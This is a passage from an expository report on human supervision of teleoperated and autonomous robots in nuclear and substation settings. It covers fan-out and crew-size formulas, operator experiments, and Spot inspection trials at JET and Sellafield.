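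*Real-time Photorealistic Mapping for Situational Awareness in Robot Teleoperation* (Page, Susbielle and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system that produces realistic-looking maps while the robot is moving. A poster by Page and colleagues, including engineers from the nuclear company Framatome, presents the system as combining the speed of the Culham team's mapping software with better images. But the more a map looks like video, the more easily a supervisor can forget that part of it may be an hour old.

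The headset operators at Culham had both video and a map, which seems the safest arrangement, but nobody tested them with only one of the two. *VRTAB-Map* (2022), a paper on the mapping software, acknowledges that many questions remain about how operators find their way around such maps.

The slow search for a good camera view at JET is the strongest argument for letting operators look from any position. A digital model allows this immediately, but operators could not rely on JET's model to show the piece of weld. *Orbital HMD*, a Delft design tried on robotic welding, instead provides live video from a camera on a moving platform. The operator wears a headset and steers the camera and the robot arm together. In a radioactive room, the platform would be another machine that could collide with something or need to be retrieved.

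Every participant in the 2021 study could move around freely, so the study has no fixed-camera result for comparison. Participants complained about having to travel to each robot, which suggests that a free viewpoint also takes effort to use.

Butters and colleagues borrowed the "fog of war" that strategy games use to hide parts of the map the player has not scouted. Opaque grey blocks covered every area that no robot had checked, and each block vanished when an exploring robot came within 1.5 metres. The supervisor could therefore see at a glance where the model was only an assumption.

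All five versions had the fog, so the experiment could not show whether it helped. The fog also shows only whether an area has been checked, not when. Once a block of fog clears, it does not return, so an area that a robot checked at the start of a shift looks the same at the end, even if a pipe has fallen there since. The model of the debris arm at Fukushima Daiichi has the same weakness. A display could let areas slowly fade after they are checked, and researchers could test this with a freeze probe, asking operators which of the objects in front of them a sensor had detected in the last minute. Neither Culham study did this.

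### The immersive room in West Cumbria

In August 2026 Sellafield Ltd, which runs the Sellafield nuclear site in north-west England, and two partners announced a different kind of display, a room that surrounds a group with a 360-degree picture. It holds up to ten people, according to AtkinsRéalis (2026), the engineering company that helped develop it with the display specialist Igloo Vision. The room is in RAICo1, a robotics centre in Whitehaven, near the Sellafield site. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) reports that RAICo1 opened in 2022 as a place to try out technology away from the restrictions of a working nuclear site.

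The room is mainly for planning. Before anyone enters a restricted area, the team can walk the route in a digital model while robots on site send live pictures of changing conditions. Engineers, operators and project managers can then discuss a job while looking at the same view. The developers also intend the room for training, monitoring remote work, and demonstrations by universities and suppliers. This is closer to JET's practice of rehearsing in a disconnected model than to driving a robot through a headset.

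AtkinsRéalis expects the room to cut time spent in hazardous environments by up to 40%, but does not say which jobs this covers, what it compares them with or how it calculated the figure. World Nuclear News repeats the figure without adding a measurement. In AtkinsRéalis's announcement, Rav Chunilal, head of robotics and artificial intelligence at Sellafield Ltd, says that a similar room at Hinton House in Cheshire is already showing its value, but he gives no figures.

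The Culham experiments tested one person at a time in a headset, so they did not measure how a virtual reality room shared by several people affects collisions or awareness, which remains unknown. Such a room should avoid the weight of a headset, but ten people looking at the same picture cannot each choose their own viewpoint.

RAICo, the collaboration behind the centre, has another virtual model whose benefit is easier to check. World Nuclear News' *Simulator aids upgrade of Sellafield robots* describes a simulation of robots in one Sellafield plant, which engineers use to test new tools and software before installing them. A software update used to mean stopping the robot while people inside the facility watched the new program run. Engineers can now send a tested update to the robot digitally with almost no downtime, and people enter the facility far less often to make physical changes.

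Sellafield could assess the immersive room in much the same way, by comparing the hours workers spend in hazardous areas on similar jobs planned with and without it. Another room is under development on the Sellafield site, close to the teams whose hours the forecast covers.

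## How many people for how many robots

JET uses a crew of five to run one pair of arms and two booms, while each participant in the filtering experiment at Culham supervised nine simulated robots alone. Much of the difference comes from how long each machine can operate without human attention. Researchers have built a formula around this time, but rescue-robot teams use another formula that gives a much larger crew.

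### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can run effectively at once. It depends on two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to bring its performance back to an acceptable level.

Suppose a plant uses several robots to read gauges under supervised autonomy. Each robot takes nine minutes to drive itself to its next gauge. The supervisor then spends three minutes pointing the camera, reading the dial and choosing the next gauge.

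Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that each robot takes up. Here that is 3 minutes in every 12, or a quarter, so one person can serve four robots. The same sum is usually written like this:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

For the gauge robots, 9 ÷ 3 + 1 gives four, because the supervisor has time to deal with three others while the first robot drives for nine minutes.

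A teleoperated robot, such as the PackBot, the Telemax or MASCOT, has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is barely above one. *ASAP-MO* (2025), a paper on robot fleets, similarly states that a person needs years of training to master the teleoperation of a single robot, and that a task needing a fleet of different robots, such as nuclear decommissioning, is beyond human capabilities.

Designers can raise fan-out by lengthening the neglect time or shortening the interaction time, but these are not equally useful. Olsen and Goodrich point out that anyone can lengthen the neglect time by slowing the robot down. If the gauge robots drove at half speed, each would need 18 minutes between gauges and fan-out would rise from four to seven. But the supervisor would still spend three minutes on every gauge, and so could read no more than 20 an hour even with three more robots.

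Halving the interaction time to a minute and a half also raises fan-out to seven robots and lets the supervisor read 40 gauges an hour. This is why Olsen and Goodrich advise designers who want one person to run several robots to focus on improving the interaction.

A better controller can reduce the time a task takes and the operator's workload. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators*, García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people in Bristol use a robot arm in Genoa to wipe surfaces for contamination samples. With the touchscreen, the operator drew a finger across live video of the surface and the arm followed, while the robot automatically kept the pressure steady. The median time fell from 5.38 minutes with a joystick to 2.50 with the touchscreen, and the average NASA-TLX workload score fell from 52 to 43.

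In a third mode, the operator started a prepared movement with one click, and workload dropped to 31. García Cárdenas and colleagues included this mode only to show how low workload could go, because a prepared movement works only when the task is fully known and nothing around the robot moves.

Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see exactly when a person is attending to a robot. Someone looking at the screen may be planning the next move or daydreaming. Fan-out is easier to measure, and Olsen and Goodrich suggest two methods. Experimenters can keep adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, which is realistic but takes many trials. Or they can give the user more robots than anyone could use, count at intervals how many are working properly, and average the counts. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) uses the equation in reverse, calculating interaction effort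 from measurements of fan-out and of how long robots stay active.

Both durations depend on more than the machine. Neglect time is shorter in a cluttered building, because the robot meets obstacles more often, and when the supervisor distrusts the robot and checks on it early. Interaction time tends to grow as robots are added, since the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

### When a robot has to wait

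The supervisor of the four gauge robots is busy for all 12 minutes of every 12-minute cycle, and the robots must arrive at their gauges in perfect rotation. If two arrive together, one waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of drones, add this waiting to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

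If each gauge robot waits a minute and a half on average, the calculation becomes 9 ÷ 4.5 + 1, and one supervisor can handle three robots instead of four. The supervisor is then busy 9 minutes in every 13.5, or about 67% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse, so a supervisor would be just under that limit with three robots and far over it with four.

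Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons a robot may wait for its supervisor. It may wait in a queue while the person helps another robot. It also waits while the person works out what is wrong and what to do, which they count as part of the interaction time. Finally, it may wait because the person has not noticed that it needs help. They call this waiting due to a loss of situation awareness, and it can last from seconds to minutes.

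One experiment simulated a person supervising four military drones attacking air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and gave the orders to arm and fire. When the researchers added waiting times to their model, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%, which would reduce a limit of nine to three.

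Loss of situation awareness was the main cause of the waiting. Waiting lowered the predicted number of robots one person could supervise by 36% even with a highly automated system, which should have removed most queues and shortened the interactions. This is another example of the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation gives the supervisor less to do, but a bored supervisor can miss a robot that has stopped.

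The formula gives every minute of waiting the same weight, but in a hazardous site some delays do much more harm than others. A drone can circle while it waits. A ground robot that stops in a narrow passage blocks the others, and its electronics go on absorbing radiation. If its tether is rubbing on an edge, a minute's delay could end the mission. Cummings and Mitchell present even their revised figure as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

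Estimates for ground vehicles are modest. In earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell cite, one operator controlled between one and eight vehicles, depending on how autonomous the vehicles were. Scholtz concluded in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators* that one operator could feasibly handle two vehicles in both dry and wooded country. That estimate used intervention times from an assessment of self-driving vehicles, along with the time people needed to understand the situation before intervening.

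Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski say there is little information about systems in which one person controls several mobile robots. For *How many Robots is too many?*, they searched for studies of such systems since 2000 and kept 35 of the 658 records they found.

### The safe human-robot ratio

The rescue-robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke start from the crew instead of the robot. Their *safe human-robot ratio* is usually quoted as:

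People = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is whatever the vehicle carries to do its job, such as a camera or a radiation meter. Each vehicle has a driver, and each payload has someone to interpret its data. One more person looks after the team's safety. One gauge robot with one camera therefore needs three people, and four such robots need nine. The fan-out formula gave one person for the same four robots.

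The two answers differ because fan-out is an upper limit on how many robots one person can attend to, while the ratio is a cautious staffing level for a robot doing a job for the first time. Fan-out is calculated from the time each robot needs a person's attention. It assumes that the robots are identical and independent, that the supervisor can safely ignore each one for a known time, and that the same person can do everything a robot needs.

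Murphy and Burke count the points of view that someone must watch. When the gauge robot reaches the corner, one person needs to watch the gap between its track and the wall while another looks for the dial and follows the dose reading. Both tasks are short, but they happen at the same time. A third person, who watches for danger, needs a wider view than either and is busiest when the other two are absorbed in their tasks. The 2011 crews at Fukushima Daiichi divided the work in a similar way without using a formula, with a navigator beside the driver and an assistant to handle the cable.

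A team can shrink the crew by showing that one person can fill two roles that share a point of view, or that a machine can reliably take over a role. If software can read the dial and raise an alarm, the payload specialist may not be needed. If the robot has driven the same route many times without help, so that its neglect time is known, one driver may be able to watch several robots. The fan-out formula becomes useful at that stage. A plant that begins with one supervisor for four new robots has assumed a neglect time that it hasn't measured.

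### Two operators and one screen

According to Kenan and colleagues, a separate operator or team runs each robot in most critical missions, and the teams coordinate by talking. Their October 2026 experiment also used one operator for each of two robots, and varied how the operators worked together.

Two operators worked in a computer model of the nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf in Austria, which the researchers built from video and laser scans of the site. One operator flew a drone with a radiation sensor, and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Both robots were teleoperated, although the ground robot's operator could turn a valve or pick up an object with a single click once the arm was within reach.

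The researchers made the robots depend on each other. The ground robot had no radiation sensor and could see little through its own camera. The drone had no arm, a limited battery and a short radio range, so it had to stay near the ground robot. The pair had to find a radiation source, shut it off with a valve, then find a rescue dummy and bring it to a safe area while the drone guided the way.

The eight pairs did this under three conditions. In two of them, both operators saw the same display, which combined the views from both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras in the plant. They sat together in one of these conditions and worked apart in the other. In the third, they sat together, but each saw only the view from their own robot's camera.

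| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission time (seconds) | 292.8 | 351.6 | 385.1 |
| Collisions per mission | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay in handing over a step (seconds) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Freeze probes answered correctly | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| NASA-TLX | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |
| Words spoken per mission | 158 | 250 | 299 |

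Operators who sat together with a shared display did best on every measure. Separate displays reduced awareness most and made the mission slowest, but hardly raised workload. Separate rooms raised workload by nearly 20 points, and skin conductance, heart rate and blinking changed in the same direction. A trust score also fell from 5.90 to 4.88 when operators were apart, which may mean they trusted each other's part of the work less.

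Sharing a room also helped awareness. Pairs with the same display scored 11 percentage points higher on the probes when they sat together. Kenan and colleagues argue that people in one room can coordinate by a glance or a gesture instead of having to put everything into words. The word counts only partly support this, because the pairs with separate displays talked most, yet their workload was hardly higher than that of the best group. Something else about having the partner in the room seems to have kept workload down.

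The display followed a study of what nuclear-sector users need, published in 2025 by Kenan, Paul Bremner and Manuel Giuliani. Kenan and colleagues conclude from it that the whole team should have access to the information, that the display should show the status a particular job needs without distraction, and that the views should extend beyond one camera. García Cárdenas and colleagues cite the same study on the drawbacks of joysticks. Operators have to memorise what the buttons do, watch a separate screen, and translate the angle of the stick into the speed of the arm, so good results depend heavily on skill and long training.

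The separate displays failed two of the three requirements because operators could no longer see their partner's camera or the three fixed cameras. Awareness may have fallen because operators had no shared picture, or simply because they lacked the outside view that crews have wanted since 2011. A fairer test would have given each operator the fixed cameras on a private screen. The researchers also didn't test pairs with both separate rooms and separate displays, so nobody knows whether the two disadvantages add up.

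All 16 participants were students, not nuclear operators, and the robots were simulated. The missions lasted between five and six and a half minutes, compared with about 65 minutes for the mock accident in Karlsruhe, and participants used single clicks instead of doing the arm work that tired the trainees there. Pairs with more skill at spatial tasks or video games had fewer collisions, but skilled operators did not report a lower workload. That finding is weak because there were only eight pairs. The differences between conditions were large, though, and all favoured keeping the crew together with a shared display.

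A site that followed this advice would still need two people for two robots. Fan-out also leaves out handover time. When one robot needs the other, a slow handover keeps both waiting, and handover time nearly tripled when the operators could not see the same picture.

### One supervisor underground

The best-known attempt to have one person supervise a team of robots was the Subterranean Challenge, a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran until 2021. Teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels and underground structures to look for objects that might lead rescuers to survivors, such as a mannequin, a backpack or a mobile phone. They had to report each object's position to within five metres. The rules allowed only one person to oversee and interact with the robots during a run.

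*Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) reviews what the teams wrote about the earlier rounds. Supervisor overload was a common problem, with two main sources.

The robots produced more reports than one person could check. In some cases they detected objects 13 times a minute, which leaves under five seconds for each. In 24 scans, one team's robots made seven false identifications and gave eight wrong positions, and the supervisor had to correct them. In fan-out terms, the robots had a long neglect time for driving but almost none for reporting.

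The supervisor also had to rescue robots, because many got stuck in rubble or narrow passages. While the supervisor took over the controls of one robot, the others carried on unwatched. Mitchell and colleagues' definition of overload includes attending only to urgent tasks, forgetting that other robots are available and losing sight of the overall plan. Cummings and Mitchell's model would count the time a robot is forgotten as waiting time.

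The displays made this harder. In the earlier rounds, CERBERUS, the team that later won the final, had no single screen for all its robots and found its interface complicated to use under pressure. The supervisor also couldn't correct a robot's position in the model when it no longer matched the robot's real position.

Teams tried several ways to reduce the load:

- **Leaving robots behind.** One team with three ground robots and two drones abandoned most of the robots that got stuck, so that the supervisor could concentrate on the rest.
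- **Automating a single chore.** A Czech-Canadian team let the software move the flippers of its tracked robot, partly to spare the supervisor and partly because commands could arrive up to 10 seconds late.
- **Automating decisions.** CoSTAR, which had 16 robots, built an automatic co-pilot that took over some of the supervisor's decisions. The team treated the person's attention as a limited resource and scheduled requests for help. It won the second round.
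- **Letting the robots drive.** Australia's CSIRO Data61 team found that its robots' own navigation was more reliable than teleoperation in difficult places.

A team that relied on teleoperation could not move several robots forward at once, as expected with a fan-out close to one. But the automated co-pilot helped only if the supervisor trusted it.

Nuclear teams could copy some of these remedies more easily than others. A contestant who left a robot behind lost one machine, but doing so in a reactor building would break the rule "do not get stuck". Nuclear teams therefore have to rescue stuck robots, and planners have to allow for the extra interaction time. In the contest, a tracked robot freed a stuck wheeled one by ramming it, but the rescuer then lost track of its own position.

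### SMuRF: six robots and a digital model

This history led Mitchell and colleagues to propose that robots should help one another directly, so that a person has to intervene less often. They call such a team a Symbiotic Multi-Robot Fleet, or SMuRF. One robot might use its thermal camera to guide another through smoke, or its arm to free another's cable. In a nuclear store, if one robot dropped something, a second could look for it before the first moved.

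The demonstration took place at RAICo1, the centre in Whitehaven that now houses the immersive room. The task was a radiation survey of a mock storage building, which contained no radioactive material. Nuclear sites have to repeat such surveys regularly after they stop operating. The robots were a four-legged Spot with an arm, three wheeled robots, a fixed robot arm and a small drone.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the robots mapped the building together and built a digital model of it. Spot fetched tools for closer scans. The wheeled robots Scout and CARMA mapped radiation levels, and CARMA found a simulated spill of radioactive liquid under a waste barrel. CARMA carried a radiation sensor and a radar that can detect liquid on a floor.

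This was mostly supervised autonomy. A single supervisor watched the robots in the digital model, could help them make decisions, and could take direct control of any of them. But a person piloted the drone by hand, so at least one of the six machines had a neglect time close to zero. The magazine does not say whether the pilot was also the supervisor. If one person did both jobs, nobody could give the other five robots full attention while the drone was in the air. Otherwise, the fleet needed two people.

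The supervisor's information was also less current than "live" suggests. Mitchell and colleagues explain that data from the survey went into the digital model after the mission because of poor wireless conditions in the building. Daniel Mitchell told the magazine that the model could provide "remarkable situational awareness", but that is easier to accept for planning the next survey than for stopping a robot during the current one.

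The system can exchange data with up to 1,600 sensors, robots and other devices, but that is a limit on the computers. Mitchell and colleagues set out to build a near-live model, show robots cooperating and test the radar. They did not set out to measure the supervisor's workload, and the magazine gives no figure for it. They remark that overload is difficult to measure and has no agreed definition, though a NASA-TLX questionnaire after the mission would have taken a few minutes. The demonstration shows that six different robots can complete a prepared survey together with very few people. It does not show how close the supervisor was to overload, or what would have happened if two robots had failed at once.

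Fan-out would be a poor guide here because the robots differ and some depend on others. If the robot with the arm stops, any robot that relies on it also has to wait, so one failure can use up the neglect time of several machines.

Baniqued, Bremner and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same engineers, describe a closely related interface for four robots in *Multimodal immersive digital twin platform for cyber–physical robot fleets in nuclear environments*. It works on an ordinary screen or in a headset. Professional robot operators from Sellafield and JAEA used it for a simulated inspection and commented on its strengths and weaknesses. This was a *heuristic evaluation*, in which experienced people look for usability problems, so it produced advice but no workload or awareness scores.

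The advice was to make the interface more flexible, treat each robot as an individual, and show more kinds of sensor data. An operator who has to rescue a robot needs to know what that particular robot can do. This fits poorly with a display that shows robots as interchangeable units, as filtering by type or distance at Culham partly did.

The interface refreshed its laser scan about every 1.4 seconds on average, and the simplified block map made from the scan about every 2.8 seconds. Baniqued and colleagues judged these rates acceptable because the map had to show walls and equipment, not fast-moving objects. Operators did no remote handling in the inspection, and the team left that for a later test.

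## Robots on inspection rounds at Sellafield, Culham and electricity substations

A robot that walks the same route every day can have a very long neglect time, because nobody needs to steer it. The supervisor works mainly before the walk, choosing where the robot goes and what it measures, and after it, checking the data it collected. Most robots doing this work are Spots, four-legged machines from the American company Boston Dynamics that can climb stairs and return to a charging dock by themselves. But some of the best-known Spot trials still relied on teleoperation.

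### How an autonomous round works

*AutoInspect*, by Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, describes how an operator first drives the Spot robot around the building by hand while its laser scanner builds a three-dimensional map. The software turns the route into a network of waypoints about a metre apart, joined wherever the robot has walked between them. Operators then remove surplus waypoints, add the charging dock and the places to inspect, and mark stretches that need special handling, such as doors and stairs. The team usually needs less than an hour from arriving at a site to the first autonomous walk.

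Boston Dynamics sells a simpler version. According to the company's *A New Way to Monitor Industrial Equipment*, the operator takes Spot along the route once, records its tasks on the way, returns it to the dock and saves the recording. Spot can then repeat the mission on a schedule or on request.

For the gauge behind the shielding wall, the checkpoint would consist of a place for the robot to stand and a point for its camera to face. The Oxford software works out where Spot is by matching its laser scans to the map about twice a second, then aims the camera at the stored coordinates. It does not use the picture to correct the aim. If the position estimate were off by a metre, the robot could photograph a pipe or a neighbouring gauge and store the image under the intended gauge's name. At Culham the estimate was reliable. In 60 photographs of the same electronics board, taken from about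 five metres away, the picture shifted by an average of roughly 50 pixels in each direction, in images 1,920 pixels wide.

Spot walks round small obstacles by itself. If something blocks a stretch completely, the software temporarily removes that stretch from the network and looks for another way. In a simulation of this, a wheeled robot met an obstacle in a passage, and its navigation program planned a long detour. Because the detour was far too long compared with the passage, the higher-level software marked the passage as blocked and found a new route to the end of the mission.

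Operators decide in advance whether Spot should continue its round or abandon it if it can't reach a checkpoint or take a reading there. Continuing collects more data, but abandoning the round suits a site where a lost robot would block a passage. Whichever they choose, when the battery is low the software blocks any new mission, even one requested by a person, and sends the robot to the nearest dock.

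A supervisor who connects during the round sees the robot's position and expected path on the map, along with a list of tasks that turn green as Spot completes them. The supervisor can review the photographs and measurements afterwards. The software can also compare laser scans from different rounds and highlight objects that have moved, but not while the robot is walking.

The supervisor learns nothing new from the robot between rounds. At Culham, Spot set out at 11:00 and 15:00, so a leak that began just after the afternoon round could go unseen for almost 20 hours unless a fixed sensor picked it up.

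The robot may also be out of contact while it walks. All of the Oxford software runs on a small computer on Spot's back and needs a network only to receive commands, so the network has to cover the whole site only if someone wants to watch constantly. Boston Dynamics lets the operator choose how often the robot communicates with the tablet that controls it. A robot that stores its route on board can walk home without a signal, which Quince could not do. But a supervisor cannot halt a robot that is out of contact, and can only review what it did on those stretches afterwards.

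### Thirty-five days around the JET machine

The Oxford Robotics Institute and UKAEA's robotics centre RACE tested the system in two long trials at Culham. The first was in a robotics test building in 2023. The second ran from 21 February to 27 March 2024 in the torus hall, the room that houses JET's ring-shaped machine. Spot walked around the outside of the machine and did not enter the ring, where MASCOT works. UKAEA's announcement, *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance*, calls the trial a world first. According to World Nuclear News' *Autonomous robot completes 35-day trial inspecting JET*, the aim was to show that a robot could do part of a fusion plant's maintenance without people making its decisions or operating it.

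In the torus hall, Spot had seven inspection points. It took ordinary photographs at two, took thermal images at three, and recorded gamma radiation for a minute at the other two. The thermal images tracked one component of the fusion machine as it cooled over 24 hours, giving staff information that did not depend on the plant's fixed instruments.

The researchers counted every time a person changed the state of the system. Minor interventions covered normal use, such as editing the map or adding a mission, and faults that did not affect the robot's work. A serious intervention meant changing or restarting part of the system while it was running, and a fatal one meant restarting all the software or the hardware.

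| | Test building, 2023 | Torus hall, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 49 days | 35 days |
| Rounds | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on rounds | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Distance walked | 13.6 km | 15 km |
| Inspection tasks completed | 673 of 730 | 571 of 653 |
| Minor interventions | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions | 9 | 1 |
| Fatal interventions | 4 | 5 |
| Longest run without a serious or fatal one | 14 days | 15 days |

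The share of completed tasks fell from 92% in the test building to 87% in the torus hall, which makes the second trial look worse than it was. Most of the 82 failed tasks in the torus hall belonged to eight rounds that never started, four of them on a weekend when staff had deliberately disabled the robot's movement. In the rounds that ran, Spot completed 571 of 581 tasks, or about 98%, compared with about 99% in the test building by the same calculation.

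In the first trial, people had to step in three times to tell the robot where it was. Several interventions came from a fault that appeared only after the robot had run for a long time, when its computer overheated and became too slow for the positioning software to keep up. The team fixed this before the second trial, and serious interventions fell from nine to one.

A fault in the tool people used to monitor the system caused all five fatal interventions in the torus hall. When an operator reconnected, the program that managed the software sometimes shut everything down. Operators reconnected often because construction and maintenance work in the hall forced them to adjust the schedule. The team suspects that the same fault caused three of the four fatal interventions in 2023, though it could not identify the fault at the time.

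Staniaszek and colleagues report an average of 140 hours between interventions in the torus hall, excluding minor ones. That is calendar time, and Spot was on its rounds for only about 2% of it. Spot needed six interventions in 19.5 hours of rounds, or one every three and a quarter hours of work. This second figure is more useful to a planner who wants a robot to patrol all day.

Of Spot's 631 failed attempts to walk from one waypoint to the next, 471 were attempts to leave the dock, so the robot stayed on its charger. The software's automatic retries resolved the other 160 failures on all but one stretch of the route. People were working in the hall throughout, so somebody could presumably have walked over to the robot if it had stopped halfway round. The trial therefore does not show the consequences of a software crash in a room that nobody can enter.

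### Spot at Sellafield, from the first trial to an off-site room

Sellafield is much more hazardous than the torus hall, and its published record contains less about autonomy. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* begins with a three-day trial in 2021, which RACE supported. In 2022 and 2023 the company chose its first uses for the robots and ran demonstrations in active parts of the site. The demonstrations showed that Spot could navigate complicated layouts and collect steady three-dimensional scans without disturbing the plant.

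In 2023/24 a customised Spot went into a C5 area, among the most heavily contaminated on the site, for the first time. The engineering company Createc had fitted it with imaging and radiation-measuring equipment. The robot completed routine inspection routes and brought back images and radiological data from a place that workers enter only in full protective equipment and under strict controls. Sending a robot instead also reduces the contaminated clothing that the site must dispose of.

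Sellafield Ltd does not say how autonomous the robot was in the C5 area. "Routine inspection routes" could mean that Spot replayed a recorded mission, or that an operator steered it along the same path each time. Only a replayed route could leave the operator free for most of the round. In a later trial of a swabbing tool on Spot, the swabbing relied on an operator's hand movements.

In the 2025 trial, Pete Allport, Sellafield's head of remote technology, teleoperated Spot from a room in Whitehaven, outside the licensed site, according to The Engineer's *Robotic dog trial at Sellafield paves way for remote site operations*. The room, at Westlakes Science Park, belongs to AtkinsRéalis and displays the picture all around the operator. It was in use more than a year before AtkinsRéalis and its partners announced the larger project at RAICo1.

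Driving a robot from outside a nuclear site creates security risks that on-site operation mostly avoids. Video has to leave the site and commands have to enter it, so an attacker could learn a building's layout from intercepted footage or move the robot with forged commands. Sellafield Ltd says that the trial used "a highly secure virtual access network" and live-streamed footage. World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* adds that AtkinsRéalis and Sellafield's remote technology group spent months beforehand setting up the digital and cyber protocols.

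AtkinsRéalis had already used this kind of access on large construction projects, but only to record and view footage. At Sellafield the link also carried steering commands, which made it riskier. The partners limited the possible harm by driving the robot in a non-critical area, where a lost connection or a fall would matter little. The announcements do not give the delay on the link or explain what Spot would do if the connection dropped. The trial therefore shows that a secure connection was possible, but not how well an operator in Whitehaven could drive Spot through a C5 area.

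An autonomous round would depend less on the remote link. If Spot stored its route on board, staff inside the fence could start the mission, and only pictures and readings would have to leave the site. A one-way flow of data is easier to protect than a control channel, and delay would hardly matter. AtkinsRéalis has a partnership with the Oxford Robotics Institute to bring autonomous inspection to nuclear power plants, according to Tomorrow's World Today, so autonomous inspection and secure remote operation may well be combined. Sellafield Ltd plans to make Spot part of routine operations, extend secure remote operation to other robots and link their data to digital models.

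### Substations, and the difference between a reading and a conclusion

Electricity companies send robots on rounds for a different reason. Staff could remove the high-voltage hazard in a substation by switching off the equipment, but the company wants to keep it running. At the Sandy Pond substation in Massachusetts, the grid company National Grid has a hall of electronic switches, five storeys high and the size of a football pitch, that convert direct current to alternating current. According to Boston Dynamics, nobody can enter the hall while it is running and little of it is visible from outside, so employees could look for leaks and other faults only during the annual shutdown.

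Spot can inspect such equipment while it is live. Dean Berlin, the engineer in charge of the robot's work, says in National Grid's *Spot robot dog carries out safety inspections* that its camera can zoom in up to 30 times on a gauge, and that its thermal camera looks for hot spots. He also values being able to repeat the inspections regularly. Thermal images from repeated visits show whether a hot connection is getting hotter.

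The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has tested robots from four suppliers, including Spot, at its site in Lenox. EPRI thinks a substation robot should charge itself, cope with obstacles, and look for problems such as overheating transformers, leaking oil and hot connections on bushings, the insulated fittings that carry conductors into equipment. It gave the suppliers a week of tests, including night runs and staged defects. Staged defects are a good test of whether a robot's sensors detect a problem because the testers know the defect is there. In a working substation, the supervisor sees the reading without already knowing whether there is a defect.

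A supervisor can misinterpret an accurate sensor reading when its cause lies outside the robot's route. For example, a robot might correctly detect that a transformer is vibrating more than it did last week. The supervisor, in an office miles away, could conclude that something inside the transformer has come loose and ask for a shutdown, when the cause is a road crew breaking up tarmac just outside the fence. Even careful study of the robot's data would not reveal this, but an engineer who drove to the substation would hear the work before getting out of the car.

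Either the robot's reading or the conclusion drawn from it can be wrong, and each needs a different check. A second sensor or a repeat measurement tests the reading, while testing the conclusion takes information from outside the robot's usual view. If every transformer on the site is vibrating more, for example, the cause is probably not inside any one of them. If the vibration stops at five o'clock, the supervisor might ask whose work ends at that time.

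Staff deliberately disabled Spot's movement for a weekend during the JET trial, but the rest of the system kept running as normal and logged about 300 failed attempts to leave the dock. The entries were accurate, but someone who saw only the log could reasonably have diagnosed a jammed dock or a broken leg. Comparing laser scans has the same limit. In the test building, the software correctly detected objects that workers had moved, but it could not determine whether a moved object was a hazard or had just been tidied away.

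An engineer can usually visit a substation to check a problem in person, but nobody can go behind the shielding wall, so a second robot or a fixed camera has to supply the wider view. Teams could also have the robot gather more evidence itself. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes conventional inspection robots as repeating a planned route and recording data for people to interpret. Boston Dynamics has now added an AI model from Google to its inspection software to read gauges and interpret site conditions. The paper proposes going further, with robots that respond to an out-of-range gauge by looking again from another angle, checking the related valve and filing a report with the evidence.

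That would catch many misread dials, and checking the valve would rule out some wrong explanations. It would not help with the roadworks unless the robot knew to look at the road. The supervisor would also receive a finished explanation instead of a photograph. A persuasive report could make a wrong conclusion harder to question, so the supervisor should still have easy access to the original image and readings.

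### Paying attention when nothing happens

Reviewing inspection rounds is dull because most find nothing. Sixty photographs of the same electronics board look nearly identical, and the supervisor has to check the last as carefully as the first. People detect less as a long watch goes on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s, in work prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps as the two-hour watch went on, and much of the decline came in the first half hour.

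A supervisor whose attention has faded may never learn that they need to take over, unlike one with the out-of-the-loop problem. Supervisors also get little feedback during long monitoring, because no one corrects them for missing a fault that nobody noticed.

Companies can have supervisors watch continuously, or have software alert them when something looks wrong. Alerts remove most of the tedium, but the software has to recognise the fault. Alerts can also be too frequent. If the Culham system had raised an alarm each time the robot failed to leave its dock, the supervisor would have received some 300 in one weekend about a robot that was meant to stay still, and might reasonably have muted them.

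Recent research on where robot operators look has not yet measured this decline. *Attune*, the 2026 paper from George Mason University, describes a tool that records a person's eye movements and then helps them explain why they looked away from one robot towards another. Twelve people with no special training each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two household robots working in a kitchen, living room or hallway. Each robot had three camera views, so the screen showed six views at once.

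The researchers calculated an attraction score for each type of robot activity. If a robot spends 10% of the session gripping, but 20% of the switches to it happen during that time, gripping scores 2. Fine arm movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, so they drew more glances than their share of the time would predict. Driving about and standing idle scored below 1. One participant described being bored when a robot got stuck and interested again once it seemed to have found something.

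This is the wrong priority for a hazardous site, because a robot that has stopped moving may have snagged its tether or lost its link, and it needs attention more than one that is turning a valve. Drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment also waited unnoticed. A display could compensate by drawing attention to any robot that has stood still for longer than its plan allows, which software can detect even if the cause is unknown.

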